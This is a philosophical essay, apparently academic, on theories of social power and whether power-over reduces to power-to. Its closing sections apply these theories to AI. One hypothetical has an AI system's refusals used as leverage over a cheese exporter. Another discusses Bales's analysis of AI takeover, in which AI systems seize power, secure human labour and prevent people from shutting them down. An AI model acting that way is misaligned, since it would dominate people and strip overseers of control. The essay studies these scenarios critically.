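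Lukes also takes from Spinoza a list of ways to hold someone in your power. You can tie a man up, take away his weapons and his means of escape, frighten him, or do him so many favours that he would rather please you than himself. Spinoza adds that you can deceive him. The landlord could use fear, gratitude or deception to make the tenant give up her dog, and the outcome would be the same, but what would free her depends on which was used. Spinoza notes that power through fear or hope lasts only as long as the fear or hope does, so a longer lease might be enough to release a frightened tenant. A deceived tenant would first have to find out the truth. An ability theorist can record the landlord's means as well as the outcome, but only by knowing a good deal about the tenant.

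### Wartenberg on the people around the relationship

Lukes's examples usually involve someone with power and someone subject to it. Wartenberg (1990), in *The Forms of Power*, also looks at the people around them. In what the publisher describes as a field theory of power, one person has power over another by having lasting control over the situation in which the other has to act. Third parties, whom Wartenberg calls peripheral agents, keep that control in place by what they can be expected to do.

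Tanabe modifies Wartenberg's view but says he keeps its basic idea. On his version, A has power over B to the extent that A controls B's social situation, meaning the courses of action available to B. These depend partly on B's circumstances and partly on how B understands and values them. A man who loses a lot of money may no longer be able to travel. A man who wrongly believes he has lost his money won't travel either. And a man whose child falls ill may know he can afford a trip but never consider it. A can therefore gain power over B by changing B's circumstances or how B understands or values them.

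Tanabe applies this to a teacher who grades her pupils. If a pupil talks out of turn, she can send him out of the room, which is clearly an exercise of power. She usually doesn't need to, because her pupils know that she will grade their participation, which is enough to make them wait their turn.

A grade is only a letter on a report, but Tanabe says pupils care about it because university admissions officers select applicants by their grades. Although most of these officers have never met the teacher and have no particular wish to make her powerful, their reliance on grades means that her opinion of a pupil's work in chemistry can determine where he studies.

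Suppose that a pupil wants to go to one of four universities, each of which requires at least a B in chemistry. If his teacher gives him a C, none of them will admit him. If two of the universities replace the requirement with their own entrance exams, the same C rules out only the other two, and if all four do so, it rules out none. The teacher still knows as much chemistry as before and has the same right to enter a grade, but she has lost power over the pupil because the universities changed their admission requirements. No single university could have taken all of that power away, since the other three would still have required the B. She might keep some of it if local employers also ask for school reports.

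The pupils' expectations matter as well. If the universities change their rules and nobody tells the pupils, the pupils will go on behaving as if the grade decided their future. A pupil who has never heard of grade requirements may ignore a teacher who could ruin his chances. An analyst therefore needs to know both what the peripheral agents will do and what the person subject to power expects them to do.

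Grades can also change how pupils see themselves. A boy who thinks of himself as "only a 'C' student", in Tanabe's phrase, may never apply to a prestigious university, even if it would have admitted him. This is close to Lukes's third dimension, although the teacher may not have intended it. Another of Tanabe's examples is less convincing. An accountant has a policy of not telling her clients about changes that make no significant difference to their finances, so she doesn't mention that one client has lost money on one investment and made it back on another. Tanabe is right that she controls his understanding of his situation, but it is hard to see which course of action this closes to him.

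Peripheral agents help explain how one person can dominate another when the two get along well. Iris Marion Young recommended Wartenberg's book to feminist theorists for this reason in her endorsement of it. For example, a husband may never raise his voice or refuse his wife anything, but she still depends on his goodwill if employers won't hire her and banks won't lend to her without his signature. A visitor who watched only the couple would not see why she depends on him.

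### Why Wartenberg puts power-over first

Wartenberg holds that social theory should take power-over, rather than power-to, as its basic notion. Tanabe, who relies on Wartenberg's understanding of power-over, sets power-to aside because it isn't limited to human beings. A hurricane has power-to, since it can do great harm. Power-over refers to a kind of relationship between people and draws attention to inequality, which is what a social theorist wants to study.

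By itself, this shows only that power-over is a good subject for social theory. Theorists can specialise in it and still accept that it is a kind of ability, just as a heart specialist accepts that hearts are organs. Dowding excludes hurricanes from social power because they can't deliberately change anyone's incentives, but still regards social power as a kind of ability.

The case of the teacher suggests a better reason, which is that we can't explain why teachers have power over pupils, or how they might lose it, without first describing how teachers, pupils and admissions officers deal with one another. On her own, the teacher can write a C on a report. She can still do this after the universities change their rules, so it can't explain why her power declined. We might say instead that she can keep a pupil out of a university. That ability does decline, but we only know this because we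 have already described those dealings.

Morriss can reply that the teacher's ableness depends on what universities do, so it falls when they stop asking for grades, as it should. I think this is a good answer to the question of what her power is. Wartenberg's point about explanation still holds, though, and it has some practical use. A reformer who wanted to reduce the teacher's power would have to know about admissions officers, and an entry such as "can get pupils to speak in turn" doesn't mention them.

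Wartenberg doesn't think all power-over is bad. He calls power "transformative" when someone uses it to increase another person's abilities, as parents, teachers and therapists often do. Lukes mentions Wartenberg's example of Plato's Socrates, who confuses young men in the marketplace so that they may come to know themselves. Tanabe describes a form of power that is meant to become unnecessary, because the person subject to it should eventually stop needing anyone's guidance. He uses this idea to argue against Patricia White, who had written that the exercise of power is always objectionable. The chemistry teacher is teaching her pupil something that will let him do without her, but at the same time her grade may keep him out of a university.

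### Haugaard's family of concepts

Mark Haugaard, a political sociologist at the University of Galway, prefers not to choose between power-to and power-over. In *Power: a 'family resemblance' concept*, Haugaard (2010) borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that the things we call games may have no single feature in common. Many games have winners and losers, but a child bouncing a ball alone is also playing one. Games resemble each other as members of a family do, where some share a nose and others a sense of humour. Haugaard thinks the same is true of power, whose family includes power-to, power-over, empowerment, legitimate power and domination.

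In the introduction to a later book, *The four dimensions of power*, Haugaard (2020) compares concepts to tools. A chisel is better than a drill for some jobs, but it would be absurd to call it the best tool in general, and he thinks it equally absurd to look for the best general definition of power. His favourite example is that English sailors used to call the left side of a ship "larboard", which was hard to tell from "starboard" when shouted into a gale. The British Admiralty eventually made "port" the official word because "larboard" had become a bad tool, not because anyone had discovered it was incorrect.

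Lukes explains the arguments about power differently. He calls power an essentially contested concept, meaning that people will always dispute its proper use because their disputes are partly moral and political. Haugaard thinks this is a step in the right direction, but he would also give up its implication that there is one concept of power, which people can't agree on.

This makes Haugaard a pluralist more than an opponent of reduction. In *The four dimensions of power*, he reports Pansardi's argument that power-to is primary and power-over derivative without disputing it, and even says that the power social movements have over others is a consequence of their power-to. He objects to any claim that one definition will serve every purpose. Dowding, who gives different uses of the word separate labels, is fairly close to this view. But Dowding expects the labels to remove the confusion,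 while Haugaard thinks the members of the family overlap and that their meanings shift when people move them between discussions.

Pluralism has a drawback. If a concept is good when it is useful, we need to know what it is useful for, and two people with different purposes may reach different verdicts about the same case without either being wrong. Haugaard's view also doesn't support the summing claim. If power-to and power-over are concepts that serve different purposes, there is no particular reason to expect that they can be measured in the same unit.

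### Elections and muggings

Haugaard also argues that power-over can be good for both sides. In *Rethinking the four dimensions of power*, Haugaard (2012) thinks many theorists are mistaken to use "power-over" as another name for domination and reserve "power-to" for everything they approve of. He compares a candidate who defeats her opponent in an election with a robber who demands "your money or your life". Each prevails over someone else, so Dahl's formula seems to treat them alike.

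The loser of the election gives way because she accepts the rules under which she lost, whereas the robber's victim complies only because of the gun. The defeated candidate can also stand again under the same rules, but the robbery gives its victim no comparable chance to gain power.

To describe this, Haugaard uses a distinction he finds in Dennis Wrong and Stewart Clegg. Episodic power is the power to prevail on a particular occasion. Dispositional power is what the rules of the game enable people to do over the longer run. An election is zero-sum in episodic power, because only one candidate gets the office. It can be positive-sum in dispositional power, which for Haugaard means that either both sides gain, or one gains and the other is no worse off. When the loser concedes and the winner allows the next election to go ahead, they make the rules more secure, which benefits everyone who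 may want to use them later, including the loser.

Suppose two parties contest five elections. One party loses the first election, which keeps it out of government for one term, but it wins two of the later ones. Now suppose instead that its rival wins the first election and cancels the rest, so the losing party never governs. Its defeat on the first election night looks the same in both cases, so if we recorded only who prevailed over whom that night, we would miss the difference that Haugaard cares about.

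Haugaard extends the argument to the control of agendas. Every set of rules keeps some options out of politics, and democratic rules exclude the option of ignoring the result of a vote. Bachrach and Baratz saw exclusion as a way of protecting the powerful. Haugaard replies that exclusion isn't domination in itself, because people couldn't rely on one another if everyone could do anything at any time. He judges rules by a standard from Immanuel Kant, under which an exercise of power is acceptable if everyone could use power in the same way and nobody serves merely as a means to someone else's ends. *Concerted Power Over* (Haugaard 2015) uses the same idea against the feminist philosopher Amy Allen, arguing that acting in concert involves power-over as well as the power-to and "power-with" she had associated with it.

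Haugaard thinks domination usually depends on giving people something. *The four dimensions of power* gives the example of an exploited employee who works without visible resistance. One of several possible explanations he offers is that she wants the wage, and perhaps also the sense of belonging that comes with the job. Her employer then dominates her through an arrangement that also empowers her, so Haugaard calls domination parasitic on empowerment. Unlike Lukes's third dimension, this explanation doesn't require her to be wrong about her own interests.

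The election example works best when the parties take turns in power. A minority of 30% of the voters, with whom nobody else ever votes, can contest every election under fair rules and lose them all. Its position is like Ruth's when her two colleagues on the committee always vote together. Haugaard grants that not all structures create equal opportunities and leaves the question of which ones are good to normative theory. So shared rules alone don't show that an exercise of power benefits both sides. That also depends on whether the losers have a realistic chance of winning later, or get something else from the rules that makes up for losing.

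### Pratto's objection

In *On power and empowerment*, the social psychologist Felicia Pratto (2015) argues that relational theories handle empowerment poorly. Researchers in her field often study power by giving one participant control over what another receives, such as by letting one decide how to split $10. These experiments can show how people behave when they have more power than someone else, but they treat power as a comparison between two parties. Pratto thinks such comparisons don't explain how people with little power could come to have enough. She cites a 2014 United Nations estimate that 805 million people were chronically undernourished. Being told that others have more power would not help them work out how to get food.

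To show that the problem is also logical, she asks whether she has more power than Montezuma, the Aztec ruler. He had a great deal of gold and could hire an army, while she can fly in an aeroplane and listen to Mozart. The question seems sensible, but a theory that defines power as a feature of relationships can't answer it, because the two of them have no relationship.

Pratto finds another puzzle in the relationship between a helpless infant and a parent committed to meeting all its needs. If power is the freedom to leave a relationship, neither of them has any. Yet the infant's goals come first, which in other relationships would be a sign that it was the more powerful. She also points out that theorists describe power both as independence from others and as something one gains through them, so a hermit would have the most power in the first sense and hardly any in the second.

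Pratto's own definition leaves relationships out. A person is empowered when they are in a state in which their goals can be fulfilled, which depends on both their capacities and what the environment offers. A skilled stonemason can't build a wall without stones, or with stones too heavy to lift. Being empowered in this sense is close to Morriss's ableness, except that Pratto measures it against people's goals and treats survival as the most basic of them.

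Haugaard's positive-sum account answers part of this. A party that loses an election under secure rules can gain from the arrangement that made it lose, and so can its opponent. A relational theorist therefore doesn't have to describe the empowerment of the weak as a loss to the strong, as would be necessary if all power-over were zero-sum. The account also makes the case of the hermit less puzzling. Rules and relationships both restrict and enable people, so someone can give up some independence and gain power by joining others.

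Wartenberg's notion of transformative power helps resolve the puzzle about the infant. The parent controls almost everything about the infant's situation and uses that control for the infant's benefit. The person whose goals come first need not be the one who controls the options, and the case is puzzling only if we assume otherwise.

Neither reply helps with Montezuma, or with a farmer who can feed her family for the first time because the rains were good. Nobody has gained or lost power over the farmer, and there may be no rule or relationship that explains the change. Haugaard can easily accept that she has become more powerful, since power-to is one of the concepts he uses. Lukes can too, now that he treats power-over as a sub-species of power-to. But a theorist who held that all power is power over someone would have to say that the farmer is no more powerful than she was before the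 rain.

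## Does the reduction succeed?

A farmer whose crop does well because of the rain can feed her family only if her neighbours leave the crop alone, the landowner lets her stay on the field and the miller agrees to grind her grain. Her new power depends on these people, even though it seems to come from the rain alone. Pansardi bases her challenge to the ability view on this kind of dependence. If power-to is itself a relation between people, power-over cannot be reduced to anything simpler.

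### What other people contribute to an ability

Theorists usually separate power-over from power-to by calling the first relational and the second dispositional. Pansardi argues in *Power to and power over* that this contrast doesn't hold, because what someone can do in a society depends on what others would do if she tried. On this view, a statement about her power-to is also a statement about social relations, and the two phrases describe two aspects of a single concept of social power. *Conversation analysis and power* quotes a stronger claim from Pansardi, that both kinds of power "consist in the changing of someone else's incentive structure" and in obtaining an outcome, even if the outcome is something a person can do by herself.

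If this is right, the ability theorists have more terms than they need. Pansardi would drop Morriss's "ableness", because it matches her own definition of power exactly. She also thinks Dowding's outcome power is social power. Under his 1996 definition, an actor has outcome power if she would get what she wants whatever other people's preferences were. Pansardi infers that anyone with outcome power must be able to override those preferences, which she takes to be the same as having social power.

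Ruth's committee is a good test of that inference. Suppose Ruth and one colleague vote for a motion and defeat the other colleague. They override his preference but don't change his incentives, since he has the same reasons to oppose the motion as before. Dowding's social power requires deliberately changing someone's incentives, so Ruth has outcome power here without social power. The woman who repairs her bicycle is a problem for Pansardi's stronger sentence too. She depends on other people not to steal the bicycle, but it is hard to name anyone whose incentives she changes by mending a puncture.

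Morriss replied to Pansardi in the same journal. He accepts that people depend on one another and thinks the point is worth making. He gives the example of an Irish property developer who argued that the state couldn't take his mansion to pay part of his debts, because he had built it himself. But Morriss thinks interdependence is a fact about the world that doesn't change the concept of ability, just as the concept of height isn't about soil even though soil affects how tall a tree can grow. This seems right, and ableness already takes account of what other people would do.

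Morriss also wants a narrower definition of power-over than Dahl's. By Dahl's formula, someone who pays the asking price for a car has power over the dealer, because she gets him to hand over a car he would otherwise have kept. Morriss contrasts her with a highway robber, who changes the terms on which his victim chooses. The dealer was already willing to sell at that price. A good haggler may be somewhat like the robber, though Morriss assumes that professional dealers have a price below which they won't sell. He also notes that the word "over" suggests height, as its counterparts in German, French and Russian seem to, and nobody would say that the buyer stands above the dealer.

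The argument that power over others is an ability started from the claim that A has power over B when A can get B to do something. The car buyer shows that someone can get another person to do something without having power over them. But the argument only needs the converse, that anyone with power over a person can get that person to do something, so Morriss can narrow the definition and keep his conclusion. The narrower definition may even help him, because a kind of ability needs some feature that other abilities lack, and changing the terms of another person's choice could be that feature.

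He has a good reason to keep "ableness" as well. People who study voting distinguish a priori power, which the rules give a voter before anyone considers how the others will vote, from a posteriori power, which takes the others' actual preferences into account. Ruth's 3/4 is a priori. Pansardi may use "power" for what Ruth can do as things stand, but she will then need another word for what the rules give her.

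In her rejoinder, Pansardi maintained that a relational interpretation best captures how social and political theorists use the concept. She added that she gave no precise definition of power-over because she was comparing two groups of definitions, not defending one. She may well be right about what interests these theorists, but this no longer contradicts Morriss, whose claim was about what power is. Neither had refuted the other when the exchange ended.

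Battegazzorre (2017), in *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate*, also found it inconclusive and proposed an intermediate position. One of his notes clears up much of the confusion by distinguishing relations from relationships. He uses "relation" for any state of affairs in which one person stands or acts in some way with respect to another, such as Smith being taller than Jones. A relationship is all the relations between particular people who deal with each other repeatedly, such as friends or colleagues. If calling power-over "relational" means only that it is a relation, Morriss can agree, because the ability to make a tenant give up her dog also involves two people. But if it means that power-over exists only within a relationship, a mugger has no power over a stranger, which is hard to believe.

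In *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate*, Battegazzorre also emphasises what the person subject to power contributes, arguing that B must be able to form a realistic expectation of what A will do. He quotes Dennis Wrong's example of a man with paranoid delusions who won't leave his house because he fears his neighbours will attack him. Wrong denies that the neighbours have power over the man. An ability theorist reaches the same verdict by asking what the neighbours can bring about. If the man would stay indoors whatever they wanted or did, they can't get him to stay in or to come out.

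### Abizadeh's four places and Kolodny's amendment

Abizadeh takes the dependence that Pansardi described and writes it into the ability itself. In Abizadeh's analysis, social power has this form:

*In structural context c, agent v has the capacity to accomplish outcomes O, helped by agents X and in spite of opposition from agents Y.*

The four places are v, O, X and Y. The agent v has the power, and O contains the outcomes v can accomplish. X contains the people whose help v relies on, and Y contains the people whose opposition v can overcome. Either X or Y may be empty. The context c, which includes factors such as laws, offices and customs, limits the whole statement.

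In the landlord's case, v is the landlord and O is the tenant giving away her dog. X might include a bailiff who would remove her once the lease ended, and Y would include the tenant. The lease and eviction law belong to c, and so do the other landlords who ask for references, because Abizadeh treats Wartenberg's peripheral agents as part of a social structure. If the law changes, the landlord may lose his power even though he, his aim, his helpers and his opponents stay the same.

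Abizadeh uses this scheme to explain why so many theorists have equated social power with power-over. He thinks they followed Weber in assuming that social power always includes a capacity to overcome resistance, and then confused overcoming someone's resistance with having power over them. Theorists outside the relational camp made the same assumption. Lukes and Haglund quote Barry, whose work Dowding developed, as calling an actor's power "his ability to overcome resistance", whether or not any resistance occurs.

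The homeowner with the fence has power despite resistance but no power over her neighbours. An orchestral conductor, by contrast, may have power over her players only with their assistance. She decides when the violins come in, but if the players refused to follow her, she might have no way of making them. Abizadeh credits Hannah Arendt with drawing attention to assistance, and distinguishes three ways of exercising power with others. People can act on a joint intention, like six friends carrying a piano. They can also coordinate strategically, or coordinate without any strategy.

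Power with some people can also be the basis of power over others, and vice versa. A police chief has power over a town's residents because her officers assist her, and they assist her partly because she has power over them. Theorists who use "power-with" only for cooperation among equals may miss how far coercion depends on cooperation.

Abizadeh's account of where other theorists go wrong fits Weber's followers better than it fits Wartenberg. Wartenberg puts power-over first because he wants to explain how third parties keep it in place, and that aim does not require assuming that every social power has to defeat an opponent. Abizadeh has therefore removed one reason for reducing all social power to power-over, but not every reason for making power-over the main subject of study.

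Kolodny (2023), in *Partners and Patients*, objects that Abizadeh's formula makes all agential power social. A hermit who rolls a boulder off a path effects an outcome without anyone's assistance or resistance, so he has social power if X and Y may both be empty. Abizadeh could reply that the formula is about capacities within a social context. In his later article on elicitory power, he observes that in such a context even the power to lift boulders depends on other people not being disposed to prevent it, for example because of who owns the land. That observation applies to a villager with a boulder but not to a hermit who lives beyond anyone's reach, and it makes nearly everything the villager can do a social power.

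Kolodny instead defines v's social power as the capacity to effect O with the assistance of X, "thereby affecting patients Y", where "patients" are the people an action affects. The hermit has no social power under this definition if moving the boulder affects nobody else, and the definition no longer includes resistance.

Suppose a mayor wants to close Mill Street to cars. The town council has seven members, including her, and decides by majority. Three of the others will vote with her and three against.

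| Place | Abizadeh | Kolodny |
|---|---|---|
| Agent v | The mayor | The mayor |
| Outcome O | Mill Street closes to cars | Mill Street closes to cars |
| Assistants X | The three councillors who vote with her | The three councillors who vote with her |
| Others Y | The three councillors who vote against her | Drivers, shopkeepers and residents whom the closure affects |

If the three opponents change their minds before the vote, Abizadeh's Y becomes empty, but the drivers still have to go round. If the councillors are instead quarrelling about a disused track that matters to nobody else, Kolodny's Y no longer includes the drivers, shopkeepers and residents, but the mayor still has three opponents to defeat. If one of her supporters defects, she loses by four votes to three, so she can close the street despite three opponents but not four. An analyst who used only Kolodny's formula could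 record that she needs three helpers, but could not separately record how much opposition she can withstand.

Kolodny better explains what makes the mayor's power a social matter, since the people who live with her decision may never have had a chance to resist it. Abizadeh's formula is more useful for finding out how secure her power is. An analyst can use both lists. If human control is defined as a capacity to decide even against opposition, an account of it must list the opponents, and a complete account would also list the people the decision affects.

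Neither amendment undermines the ability view, because both formulas begin with a capacity to bring about outcomes and then specify the other people involved. A defender of the relational view can fairly say that half of each definition is now about those people.

### Is the definition of power circular?

Abizadeh and Kolodny both use the word "capacity", which raises the question of what a capacity is. In *On the Concept of Power*, Parietti (2015) argues that the standard definitions of power can't explain this because they are circular. Dahl measures A's power by what A "can" make B do. But "can" means "has the power to", so the definition amounts to saying that people have power if they have the power to get what they want from others. Parietti finds the same problem in the philosopher John Searle's definition of A's power over someone as being able to get that person intentionally to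 do what A wants. Morriss's account is circular too, because "capacity", "ability" and "ableness" are only other words for power.

One reply is that every definition is circular in a sense. If a human being is a rational animal, then a rational animal is a human being. Parietti answers that a definition of this kind breaks a concept into parts, while the usual definitions of power only give instances. If the landlord can make his tenant give up her dog, he has some power, but we still haven't learned what power is. Parietti also doesn't accept that we already understand the word well enough, as we do "causation". He thinks relying on that understanding would leave us with an idea that fits engines as well as people, and that people who want to act politically need a better one.

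Parietti proposes that power corresponds to the category of possibility, as opposed to necessity. Someone who knows how to play the guitar lacks the power to annoy people with his music if he has no guitar or is too shy to play for a critical audience. Parietti concludes that a powerful person must really have alternatives and be aware of them.

We can test the charge of circularity on definitions that avoid the word "can". Dahl's measure, M = p₁ − p₂, contains only probabilities, which one could estimate by watching what students do with and without a threat. We need the word again to ask whether Dahl can make the threat. But uttering a sentence is a much simpler ability than making Jones read a book, so the measure has explained something. Abizadeh avoids the word altogether by asking whether an outcome would come about if the agent favoured it. His test has a different weakness. A man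 terrified of water might cross a river if he wanted to, but he could never bring himself to want to, and many people would say that he can't cross.

Parietti could object that "would" and "if" are still about what is possible. That is true, but it is also true of his own definition, and "possible" would not much help someone who didn't understand "can". He describes a category as a concept so general that it has no content of its own. Power-to is probably better understood as one of several basic ideas that we explain in terms of one another. This limits what any definition of power can achieve, so it is not a particular fault of the ability view.

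A definition with "can" in it may also be informative. *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* (2018) defines agents' power with respect to an outcome as the extent to which they "can voluntarily determine whether that outcome occurs". If both of Ruth's colleagues want her motion, it will pass however she votes, so by this definition she has no power over the result. Dowding counts the same situation towards her 3/4. The two definitions conflict in this case, which they couldn't do if they were empty.

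The circularity hardly affects the reduction, because Morriss can establish that power over others is an ability without first defining ability, just as a zoologist can establish that whales are mammals without first defining life. Parietti agrees that power-over depends on power-to. He regards the equivalence of "can" and "having the power to" as the shortest way to show this, and credits Morriss with stating the argument as clearly as anyone.

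Another of Parietti's arguments seems more threatening to the reduction. He thinks there can be a great deal of domination with hardly any power, and mentions Gormenghast, the castle in Mervyn Peake's fiction, where ritual binds everyone so strictly that the Earl at the top is as powerless as his subordinates. If domination is a form of power-over, this seems to be power-over without any ability. But it isn't clear that the Earl has power over anyone. If he can't excuse a servant from the ritual or impose a different one, then by Dahl's formula he has no power over the servant in this matter, and Morriss would say the same. Everyone in the castle is constrained, and no one has the power to change that. This may be just as bad for the servants, but it doesn't show that power-over can exist without ability.

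### How far the reduction succeeds

The translation claim holds up well if the statements about ability are detailed enough. "The landlord can get his tenant to give up her dog" leaves out a lot. A better version would add that he can do it by mentioning his dislike of dogs, under the present law, with a bailiff's help if necessary, and that he can overcome her objections but not her brother's lawyer. It seems that such a statement could include any fact about his power over her. If she wants to please him because he has deceived her, that can be added too.

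But the translation doesn't remove the relationship. The longer version refers to a tenant, a brother, a lawyer and a bailiff, and writing it requires investigating how these people deal with one another, so Wartenberg's point about explanation still holds. Translating in the other direction, from ability into power over people, works less well. Pansardi is right that the farmer's power to feed her family depends on her neighbours, but this doesn't give her power over them, and the hermit with his boulder depends on nobody.

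The species claim succeeds too, for the kinds of power-over that most of these writers have in mind. Dahl's policeman, Lukes's judge and Wartenberg's teacher can all get other people to do things. Morriss's narrower definition also explains what sets this ability apart from other abilities, such as buying a car at the asking price. Abizadeh's elicitory power may be an exception, because others supply what someone wants without that person doing anything. If this is a form of power, and people can have it over one another, then some power-over is not an ability to bring things about by acting.

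So the reduction mostly succeeds as a claim about concepts. Lukes had good reason to accept it in 2005, and a relational theorist can accept it without changing what they study.

### Why there is still no single total

One kind of thing can matter for reasons that don't apply to the rest of its category. Perjury is a kind of speech, but a judge cares about it because of what it does to the trial, not because of how much the witness has said. Power over others may likewise be a kind of ability and still matter for a reason unrelated to how many things people can do.

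Pettit (2026) describes such a reason in *Domination and Subordination*. On his account of the Romans, a free person could choose as she wished within a standard range of choices, whatever other people wanted her to do, and the law protected her in this. A slave had no such independence, however much latitude the master allowed. Suppose a slave's master lets her do everything that her free neighbour does, and also gives her money to travel. She can do more than her neighbour, who is too poor to leave town, but by the Roman standard she is still entirely unfree.

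Morriss could answer that a complete list of abilities does record the difference. The neighbour can go to market even if someone forbids it, while the slave can go only if her master doesn't object. In Abizadeh's terms, the slave has no ability that she can exercise despite her master's resistance. This is a good answer, and it supports the translation claim. But to get a total from the list, an analyst must decide how much permitted travel makes up for the loss of protection against the master, and on the Roman view no amount does. Pettit adds that modern versions of the idea allow for degrees, so that any lack of independence reduces a person's freedom somewhat. An analyst could then compare how independent two people are, but would still have to decide how much travel makes up for a given lack of independence.

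Not everyone accepts this account of freedom. Pettit writes that Kolodny has challenged the role that Pettit and other neo-republicans give it. But the case against a single total does not depend on the word "freedom". It requires only that something is wrong with the slave's position that permitting more activities would not fix.

The summing claim has more trouble when the abilities belong to different people, because one person may use an ability to stop someone else from using theirs. Suppose two farmers take water from the same stream. At first each can water 10 fields, and neither can stop the other. Then they both buy pumps. There is enough water for each to irrigate 15 fields, but the upstream farmer's pump is strong enough to run the stream dry before it reaches his neighbour.

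| Fields each farmer can water | Before the pumps | After the pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream farmer | 10 | 15 |
| Downstream farmer, if the other allows it | 10 | 15 |
| Downstream farmer, even if the other opposes it | 10 | 0 |

The two farmers can irrigate 30 fields between them, up from 20, if the upstream farmer leaves the water alone, but only 15 if he doesn't. To choose a single figure, an analyst has to decide whether to count an ability that the downstream farmer has only as long as her neighbour permits it. Adding up all the new abilities would be even worse, because the upstream farmer's ability to run the stream dry, and so his power over his neighbour, would count as a further gain.

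A more careful method would count only what can happen together. Battegazzorre mentions that the political philosopher Ian Carter measures a person's freedom by her "compossible" actions, those she can perform in combination. This handles the buyer who can afford either of two cars but not both, and Jones, who can no longer pass the course without reading the book. An analyst could extend the method to the two farmers by listing the combinations open to them jointly. In one, each farmer waters 15 fields, and in another, the upstream farmer waters his 15 and his neighbour's crops die. Both belong on the list because both are possible, although only the upstream farmer can choose between them.

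## When AI raises people's abilities and also gains power over them

The downstream farmer could water more fields after the pumps arrived, but only as long as her neighbour let her. AI can put people in a similar position even when they aren't competing with anyone, because whoever supplies a new ability can often withdraw it.

### An exporter and 64 countries

Suppose Ines makes cheese and sells it abroad. She fills in the customs forms by hand and can sell in any of 4 countries, whatever anyone else does. Then she starts using an AI system that handles the forms, the labelling rules and the letters to buyers. As long as the system does this work, she can sell in any of 64 countries. If it refuses, she can sell in only 2, because two of the original four have since stopped accepting paper forms.

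| | Before the system | After |
|---|---|---|
| Countries Ines can sell in with all the help available | 4 | 64 |
| Countries she can sell in even if the system refuses | 4 | 2 |
| Countries the system can close to her by refusing | 0 | 62 |

Ines's power with assistance has grown sixteenfold, while her power despite refusal has halved. She used to be able to sell in four countries without the system, and now she can sell in two. An analyst who recorded only the first row would miss this loss, but a careful list of Ines's own abilities would include it.

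Suppose instead that all four countries still take paper forms, and that Ines has learned from using the system how to fill in the forms for four more countries. With the system's help, the number of countries she can sell in has risen from 4 to 64. Without it, the number has risen from 4 to 8. But the system can now cut her range from 64 countries to 8 by refusing to help, and before she started using it, nothing could cut her range. If we count only human abilities, we record both of her gains but miss the system's new power over her.

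The gap between 64 and 8 shows only that Ines is exposed to something, so it doesn't supply the missing fact. Suppose a new shipping route had raised her range to 64 countries, and a bad storm would cut it back to 8. The two figures would be the same, but a storm can't make demands. Whoever controls the system's refusals can ask Ines to change her prices or stop criticising the company, and she could lose 56 countries if she says no.

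The ability view can account for this difference if the ledger also lists the system's abilities. It would then include a new entry, "can cut Ines's range from 64 countries to 8", and the storm case would have no similar entry. The second version of the story is therefore an objection to anyone who treats a list of what people can do with AI as a complete account of power, but not to Morriss or Dowding, who would insist on including that entry.

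On the relational view, the analyst doesn't have to compare two lists to work this out. Nobody used to be able to decide whether Ines sold cheese in Peru, but now somebody or something can, even if the answer is always yes. She once needed no permission to sell anywhere, and she now needs it for 56 of her 64 countries. Her standing has changed, and it would have changed in the same way if the system had given her 640 countries.

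Someone could object that declining to help a person isn't power over them. A baker who won't sell bread to a customer has no power over her if there is another baker across the road. This is a good objection, and it applies to Ines too. If a second system would do the same work, she could still sell in 64 countries after the first one refused, so a threat to refuse wouldn't worry her much. The objection that a refusal would still leave her better off than when she started is less convincing. By then she may have hired twenty people and borrowed money on the strength of her sales, so a fall to 8 countries could bankrupt her, even though 8 is twice as many as she used to have.

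*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for disempowerment in people's conversations with AI assistants, defines one form of it by outcomes rather than abilities. A user can therefore count as disempowered even if none of her abilities have declined.

### Bales on three ways to lose power

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales considers what could happen to humanity as a whole if AI systems actively seized power. He points out that most writers on this subject try to show that AI systems might acquire a great deal of power, but few explain why people would then have less. He therefore mostly assumes that AI systems might acquire this power, and also that their goals include no concern for human flourishing, and examines whether people would lose power as a result.

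The loss could take three forms. One is domination, which for Bales means that someone has illegitimate power over you. Like Lukes, he thinks that power over people can be harmless, and he borrows Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach whose players have agreed to his power and benefit from it. Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but he suggests that it matters whether someone could use the power against the interests of the people under it, or without considering those interests at all.

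People could also lose the capacity to build good lives for themselves, including the ability to get food and shelter and form relationships. Bales calls this incapacitation. In the third form, disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A human dictator who made all those decisions would not disenfranchise humanity in this sense, because a human would still be deciding.

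These losses can occur separately. Ines is not incapacitated, since she can do more than before. Whether she is dominated depends on whether the power over her is legitimate, which the figures 64 and 8 don't show. They don't measure disenfranchisement either, since everyone could become able to do more in their own life each year while AI systems took over the decisions about where society as a whole was going.

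### Why a gain for AI need not be a loss for people

A quick argument seems to connect AI's gain with people's loss. Bales says that power has a "dual nature" if one party's gain in it always disempowers another. The argument then goes:

1. Power-over has a dual nature.
2. AI systems will acquire power-to.
3. So humans will be disempowered.

This is invalid because the two premises are about different things. Writers who expect AI systems to seek power usually rely on the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that certain things, such as money and technology, are useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all try to get them. Bales observes that this thesis is about being able to achieve things, and one party can become able to achieve more without anyone else losing. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do many things she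 couldn't do before, while her patients, no longer ill, can also do more.

The first premise also needs some revision. By Bales's own account, the basketball coach has power over his players without disempowering them, so strictly speaking the dual nature belongs by definition to domination, not to all power over others.

The argument does not work for someone who holds the ability view, on which power-over is a kind of power-to. Even if all power over people is ability, an AI system can gain many abilities that give it no power over anyone. Someone who holds either view therefore needs a further reason to expect people to lose power.

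Bales avoids the more familiar claim that power is zero-sum. He notes that gains and losses can sum to zero only if they share a measure, and that what one party gains may not be what the other loses. In the second version of Ines's case, the system gains an ability to refuse her, while she loses her independence, rather than an ability, in a matter where nobody else used to have a say.

### Two better arguments, and what could go wrong with them

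Bales repairs the argument in two ways. One is to show that AI systems would acquire power over people as well as power-to. Power over people could serve the systems' other goals by securing people's labour, or by preventing people from shutting the systems down or building a rival.

Bales finds two answers in Allen to whether people would then be dominated. On the first, power over someone is domination unless its holder uses it for that person's benefit, which these AI systems would not be doing. On the second, it is not domination if the person does in fact benefit. A system that controlled people by paying them good wages might therefore dominate them on the first view but not on the second. Bales thinks this would still be domination, and that one would have to weigh its harm against the benefits.

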